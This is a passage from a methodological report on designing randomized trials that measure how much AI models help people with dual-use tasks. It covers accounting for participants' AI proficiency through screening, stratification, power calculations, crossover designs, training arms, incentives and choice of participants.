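An hour of testing per person adds little to a long trial. Active Site scheduled each participant for 156 hours, so the battery would have added less than 1%. It would be much harder to justify in an experiment like the one on German apprentices, who had 20 minutes for each task. A short trial could keep only the questions about use and the knowledge test, which together take about 17 minutes. It could also add Li and colleagues' two-minute prompt-writing task if the trial's researchers are willing to test whether that task predicts anything.

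## Designing a trial that accounts for AI proficiency

Researchers who have tested participants' AI proficiency can use the scores when choosing who takes part, assigning access to the model, or analysing the results. Some of these uses make the estimate of average uplift more precise, and others change which people the estimate applies to. Few trials are large enough to show whether uplift depends on skill.

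### What practitioners advise

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers, who described several ways to deal with differences in AI skill. A team can screen people for proficiency at recruitment, stratify the randomization by earlier experience, give everyone introductory training, or control for skill in the analysis. Paskov and colleagues consider the standard remedies from other fields inadequate for uneven AI literacy. That seems too pessimistic about differences within a trial, because stratification works as well for AI skill as for age or education. Their assessment is fairer for changes in skill over time, which no method of assigning participants can correct for. One interviewee pointed out that the same people would perform differently six months later because they would know the tools better.

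The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* mainly covers tests of models without participants, but an appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. The interviewees noted that participants often use the model less than researchers expect, and that some rely on it too much and forget that they can search the web. Most interviewees thought that in a trial meant to find the most a model can do, participants should already know AI tools or receive training in them. The appendix advises evaluators to disclose both the training they gave and the AI experience participants already had. This disclosure takes a paragraph, and it would have made several of the misuse trials much easier to interpret.

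*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, contains 33 guidelines, several of which concern user skill. It recommends that researchers measure AI literacy and domain expertise before randomization and, in trials with fewer than 500 participants, randomize in blocks within groups defined by those measures. They should also specify in advance which subgroups they will compare, and avoid giving the treatment arm extra training along with the model. Most of this is established practice in medicine, economics and psychology. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the whole set of guidelines improves uplift trials.

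### Restricting eligibility and training everyone

The simplest way to control participants' skill is to admit only people who score within a certain range on a skill test. Because screening happens before assignment, it does not bias the comparison between the arms. The trial then estimates uplift only for people in that range. Screening may also select for other traits. For example, people who pass a difficult prompting test may be unusually good programmers. The *STREAM (ChemBio)* appendix raises a similar concern about AI companies using their own employees as participants, since employees may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers.

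Alternatively, researchers can train everyone before assignment, as Active Site did. The trial then estimates uplift among people with at least that much training. Researchers should give the skill test after the training, so that the scores describe people as they enter the trial. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials could offer stronger and more frequent training. Extra sessions are easy to add before assignment but awkward during the trial, because either the control arm attends lessons on a tool it cannot use, or only the treatment arm attends and the arms differ in more than access.

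*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that training only the treatment arm can also leak domain knowledge. Suppose an instructor in the PCR exercise uses a photograph of a blank gel to show beginners how to upload an image. The instructor will probably mention some reasons gels come out blank. Beginners in the treatment arm then know something about PCR that the control arm doesn't, and the estimate of the model's uplift includes the benefit of that knowledge. Training both arms or using examples from an unrelated subject avoids this.

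*Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (2025) tested a statistics assistant called PowerGPT with 36 people from two universities, who had to choose statistical tests and calculate sample sizes. The researchers stratified by university, assigning nine people from each to PowerGPT and nine to the comparison group. The PowerGPT group also received brief training in using the tool for power analysis, which was part of the task, so some of their advantage may have come from the training.

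### Stratified randomization step by step

Stratified randomization keeps the full range of skill in the trial while making sure that the arms match. For a trial of 150 people, the procedure could be:

1. Give everyone the skill test before anybody knows who will get the model.
2. Divide participants into strata at a cutoff chosen in advance, for instance from a pilot study. In this example, 75 people are highly skilled and 75 are less skilled.
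3. Assign people within each stratum in small blocks. In a block of four, two people get the model and two do not, in one of six possible orders chosen at random. The two arms then never differ by more than two people within a stratum, even if recruitment stops early. Varying the block size keeps staff from predicting the next assignment.
4. Hide the list of assignments from the staff who enrol and score participants. In Active Site's trial, an independent statistician generated the list with a program that drew on a public source of random numbers, and uploaded it to a system that concealed it from staff.
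5. Calculate uplift separately in each stratum, then average the results, weighting each stratum by its share of participants.

Researchers who stratify by skill can easily forget to account for the strata when they compare the arms. This omission hardly changes the estimate, but the reported standard error will usually be too large because it ignores the precision gained by balancing the arms on skill.

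Researchers can add domain skill as a second characteristic, which gives four strata. They can't add many more, because five yes-or-no characteristics would create 32 strata with fewer than five people in each. Many blocks would be incomplete, and the arms could become unbalanced again.

Arms balanced on skill can still differ in other ways that affect the result. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment on ways of working with AI at the clothing company Gap Inc. The researchers randomized pairs of colleagues within each business function, constraining the assignment so that the arms were similar in job level and comfort with AI. But every control pair worked in the morning and every treatment pair in the afternoon. If people write worse plans after lunch, the experiment would understate the benefit of the treatment, even if the arms matched on comfort with AI. The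 paper discusses this limitation.

### How much a trial of 150 people can show

Suppose the task is again the harder one, on which 10% of people in both strata succeed without the model, and 15% of less skilled and 40% of highly skilled people succeed with it. Each stratum has about 37.5 people in each arm, or in practice 37 or 38. The standard errors of uplift in the two strata are:

less skilled: √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 37.5 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 37.5) = 0.076

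highly skilled: √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 37.5 + 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 37.5) = 0.094

The strata are the same size, so average uplift is half the sum of the two uplifts, and its standard error is:

½ × √(0.076² + 0.094²) = 0.060

The difference in uplift between the strata has a standard error of:

√(0.076² + 0.094²) = 0.121

Power is the chance that a trial will find a statistically significant result when the effect is real. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is approximately:

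power = Φ(effect ÷ standard error − 1.96)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| | Effect (points) | Standard error (points) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift, less skilled | 5 | 7.6 | 10% |
| Uplift, highly skilled | 30 | 9.4 | 89% |
| Average uplift | 17.5 | 6.0 | 83% |
| Difference in uplift between strata | 25 | 12.1 | 54% |

The trial is a good test of average uplift, but it has only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting that highly skilled people gain more, even though they gain six times as much. The standard error of the difference in uplift is twice that of the average uplift. If the difference and the average were the same size, researchers would need four times as many people to detect the difference with the same power, which is the rule of thumb in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.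 In this example, the difference is larger than the average, so about 275 people would give 80% power to detect it.

The calculation shows that the same guidelines are too optimistic when they justify stratification partly by saying it "enables adequately powered subgroup analyses". Simple randomization would also have put roughly half of each skill group in each arm, so the estimated difference between the strata would have been almost as precise without stratification. Stratification also adds little precision to the estimate of average uplift in a trial of this size. Its main benefit is that it balances the arms on skill, so a chance imbalance in skill can't explain the result.

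Researchers can improve the subgroup comparison by recruiting similar numbers of highly skilled and less skilled people. If only 30 of the 150 participants were highly skilled, the power to detect the 25-point difference would fall to about 35%. However, equal recruitment makes the estimate of average uplift less precise when the population of interest is mostly less skilled. For a population that is one-fifth highly skilled, the standard error would be 6.4 points with equal recruitment and reweighting, compared with 5.7 points if the sample matched the population's mix.

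When power is low, significant subgroup results also tend to overstate the true difference. In this trial, the measured difference has to exceed about 24 points to be significant. If researchers ran the trial many times, the significant results would average about 34 points, although the true difference is 25.

A common mistake is to test uplift separately in each stratum and compare whether the results are significant. Suppose the model raises success from 10% to 27.5% in both strata, so skill doesn't affect uplift. Each test has about 51% power, so about half the time one stratum will show a significant uplift and the other will not, and a careless reader will conclude that skill affects uplift. Researchers should instead test the difference in uplift between strata, as the guidelines recommend.

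RAND's cyber trial was nearly the same size as this example. On its easiest attack, the uplift for novices and technical participants differed by 13 points. The standard error for a comparison between two groups is around 12 points, so chance alone often produces a gap of about that size. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly describe the evidence of greater uplift among novices as limited.

The guidelines recommend a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI, because early false positives could mislead a young field. At that threshold, the trial's power falls to 54% for average uplift and 23% for the difference. Reaching 80% power would require about 240 people for the average and about 470 for the difference. A strict threshold makes sense for a company's claim that its product raises productivity, but it is riskier for a misuse trial, because a safety team that reads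 "not significant" as "safe" would miss a real uplift of 17.5 points nearly half the time. Reporting the confidence interval, which the guidelines also recommend, reduces this danger.

### Covariate adjustment and matched pairs

Dividing people into two strata treats everyone above the cutoff as equally skilled. Researchers can stratify on the cutoff when they assign access and still use the full scores in the analysis, with a regression of this form:

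result = α + τ × T + β × (S − S̄) + γ × T × (S − S̄)

T is 1 for people with the model and 0 for the rest, S is the skill score, and S̄ is its average. The coefficient τ estimates average uplift, β estimates how results vary with skill in the control arm, and γ estimates how much uplift changes with each additional point of skill. If uplift rises linearly with skill and the scores are normally distributed, splitting participants at the median score discards about 36% of the information about γ. Using the full score keeps that information and requires no extra data.

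Adjusting for the score makes the estimate of average uplift more precise if the score predicts results within each arm. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error by 13%, about the same gain as recruiting a third more people. A test of AI skill alone may not predict results that strongly, because skill with a model matters little in the control arm. A short practice version of the task itself would often predict them better, and the guidelines recommend using one as a covariate.

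In a very small trial, researchers can use matched pairs instead of strata. They rank participants by skill, pair those with adjacent ranks, and flip a coin to decide which member of each pair gets the model. They then analyse the difference within each pair. With ten people, as in the Los Alamos pilot, this would prevent the practised users from all landing in the same arm.

Matching has drawbacks, however. Analyzing ten people as five pairs gives less information about the variability of results than comparing two groups of five, so the confidence interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 2.31. Matching therefore narrows the interval, on average, only if paired people's results correlate at more than about 0.3. If one person drops out, a simple paired analysis also discards their partner's result. Five pairs are also too few to show how uplift varies with skill, because one unusual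 pair could create or hide the pattern.

### Crossover designs and carry-over

In a crossover trial, each person works both with and without the model and serves as their own control, so stable differences in skill can't distort the estimate of average uplift. If everyone does many tasks under each condition, researchers can also roughly estimate each person's uplift and relate it to the skill score.

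The weakness of the design is carry-over, where working under one condition changes how people do under the next. Suppose 40% of beginners in the PCR exercise succeed without the model and 60% succeed with it. Half start with the model and half without it, and each person gets a new fault to fix in the second round. Those who start with the model learn enough from it that 50% succeed when they later work alone, so their apparent uplift is only 10 points. The group that started without the model shows the true uplift of 20 points, so the trial's average estimate is 15.

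Carry-over can also make uplift look too large if people do worse after losing the model, as they did in Liu and colleagues' experiments. If beginners who had used the model then succeeded only 30% of the time without it, the same calculation would give an average uplift of 25 points.

Randomizing the order cancels out effects that are the same for everyone, such as fatigue, but it doesn't remove carry-over. Researchers can look for carry-over by comparing the unaided results of people who worked alone first with those of people who had already used the model. This compares different people, so it needs a large sample, which the crossover was meant to avoid. Using only the first round gives an unbiased estimate but discards half the data.

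The trial in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used a crossover for short written questions and separate groups for long coding tasks. This makes sense because a short question is less likely than a long project to teach people something that helps with the next one. But participants in the crossover worked for two months, so they may have learned biology from the models and used it in their sessions without them, which would make the estimated uplift too small. They may also have become better at using the models, in which case the estimate is an average over beginner and more practised use. The researchers alternated the conditions in a fixed pattern, so participants could predict which came next. Randomly assigning the condition for each question would have prevented that.

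A crossover trial works much better for a series of separate questions than for a laboratory skill, because someone who has learned to grow cells with a model's help can't unlearn it for the control condition.

### Randomizing training as well as access

None of the designs so far shows what teaching people to use a model would add, because that requires researchers to randomize the teaching too. A two-by-two design does this by creating four groups, as in this imaginary trial of less skilled people:

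| Success rate | No model | Model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 15% |
| Training | 10% | 25% |

Uplift is 5 points without training and 15 points with it, so training adds 10 points. A trial that bundled the model with the training, as the BCG data-science experiment did, would measure only the combined 15 points.

The group with training but no model shows whether the training teaches domain knowledge that helps with the task even without AI. If 13% of that group succeeded instead of 10%, it would have done so. Uplift among trained people would then be 12 points, and training would have added 7 points to uplift.

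*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) used a related design to study AI that makes predictions for cancer diagnosis. Participants practised and then did a final task, with AI help in one stage, both or neither. Average accuracy was 67.8% with no AI help, 71.0% with help only in practice, 75.5% with help only in the task, and 81.3% with both. Help during the task therefore raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for people who had practised without it and 10.3 points for people who had practised with it. The training was practice at diagnosis with AI help, not a course on using AI, so its benefit could reflect better diagnostic skill, more skill with the tool, or both.

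The main drawback of a two-by-two uplift trial is its size. With the success rates in the table, researchers would need about 1,550 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the 10 percentage points that training adds to uplift. They would need only about 500 if they gave everyone the model, trained half of them, and compared the two groups' success rates (15% without training and 25% with it). But they would have to assume that the training doesn't help people without the model. They could check for a large effect of this kind by including a small group that gets the training but not the model.

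### Pay and cheating

Volunteers on a flat fee may give up sooner than an attacker would, which makes the model look less useful than it would be to a determined person. The *STREAM (ChemBio)* appendix therefore recommends setting pay so that participants are about as motivated as the people in the threat model. It suggests an hourly rate suited to their skills, plus bonuses for reaching milestones. Money is unlikely to reproduce an attacker's motives exactly, but it can give participants a reason to try again.

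Bonuses also give the control arm a reason to cheat. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* cites the lack of bonuses for most people doing its written tasks as some reassurance, because they had little to gain from secretly using a chatbot. Without bonuses, however, they also had less reason to persist.

Control participants who are good with chatbots may be the most tempted to use them, and they would benefit most. Suppose that in the 150-person trial, a fifth of the highly skilled control group secretly uses the model and does as well as the highly skilled treatment group. The control group's success rate rises from 10% to 16%, and measured uplift for highly skilled people falls from 30 points to 24. If less skilled people follow the rules, the measured difference in uplift between the strata shrinks from 25 points to 19.

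Active Site reduced this risk by giving participants laptops and phones, with AI tools blocked for the control arm. Some practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also suggest an amnesty after the trial, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty so that researchers can exclude their data. Excluding data can create a new bias, though, because people who cheat may be more determined than those who don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping all participants in their randomly assigned arms for the main analysis, and estimating the effect of actual use separately. The admissions can still help researchers judge how far the main result may understate uplift.

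### Typical users or the most proficient

Practitioners disagree about how skilled the participants in a misuse trial should be. Most of those interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* preferred trained or experienced users. This preference makes most sense for downloadable models, which some people will have years to master. Hong and colleagues caution that their trial of novices may not suitably estimate "worst-case" risk, and that more proficient novices might have achieved more.

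When highly skilled people gain more from AI, testing them also takes far fewer participants. With the success rates above, a trial of only highly skilled people would need about 60 participants for an 80% chance of detecting their 30-point uplift, while a trial of only less skilled people would need nearly 1,400 for the same chance of detecting their 5-point uplift. If highly skilled people with plenty of time gain almost nothing, others will probably gain little too. But this inference could be wrong if people who are good with models already know how to do the task and so have less to gain from help.

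The argument for testing more typical users is that most people who try to misuse a model may not be experts at prompting. Suppose 100 people attempt the task and 10 of them are highly skilled. If the model raises the success rate by 30 percentage points for the highly skilled and 5 points for everyone else, it adds 3 successes in the first group and 4.5 in the second, or 7.5 in total. Applying the highly skilled group's result to all 100 people would predict 30 additional successes, four times the actual number. Testing only highly skilled people would also hide that most of the additional successes come from less skilled ones.

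*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends matching elicitation effort to what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources, then adding a margin because techniques improve after release. For a trial, this means choosing participants as skilled as the expected attackers and allowing for further learning. But nobody knows how skilled those attackers are. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* concludes that a truly representative sample is probably impossible and recommends recording as much about each participant as ethics rules allow.

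Much of the disagreement disappears once researchers name the decision that the trial is meant to inform.

| Decision | Suitable participants |
|---|---|
| Whether to let people download a model | Highly proficient users with time to practise |
| Which safeguards a hosted model needs now | People as skilled as the likely attackers, with a margin for improvement |
| Whether to buy a model for existing staff | Staff with their present skills |
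| Whether to pay for training as well | The same staff, with training randomized |

A stratified trial can inform more than one of these decisions if researchers specify in advance which stratum's result applies to each decision and recruit enough people in that stratum. The 150-person trial has 89% power for highly skilled people, so their result could support a decision about downloads. If the trial measured an effect of exactly 5 points for less skilled people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −10 to 20 points, which is too wide to show whether giving them access to a hosted model is safe.

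Results for typical users may also go out of date faster, because both the users and the tools improve. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating an assessment as valid for a limited time. The AI agent that Sperisen and colleagues tested surpassed the results of RAND's cyber trial about three months after the trial ended.
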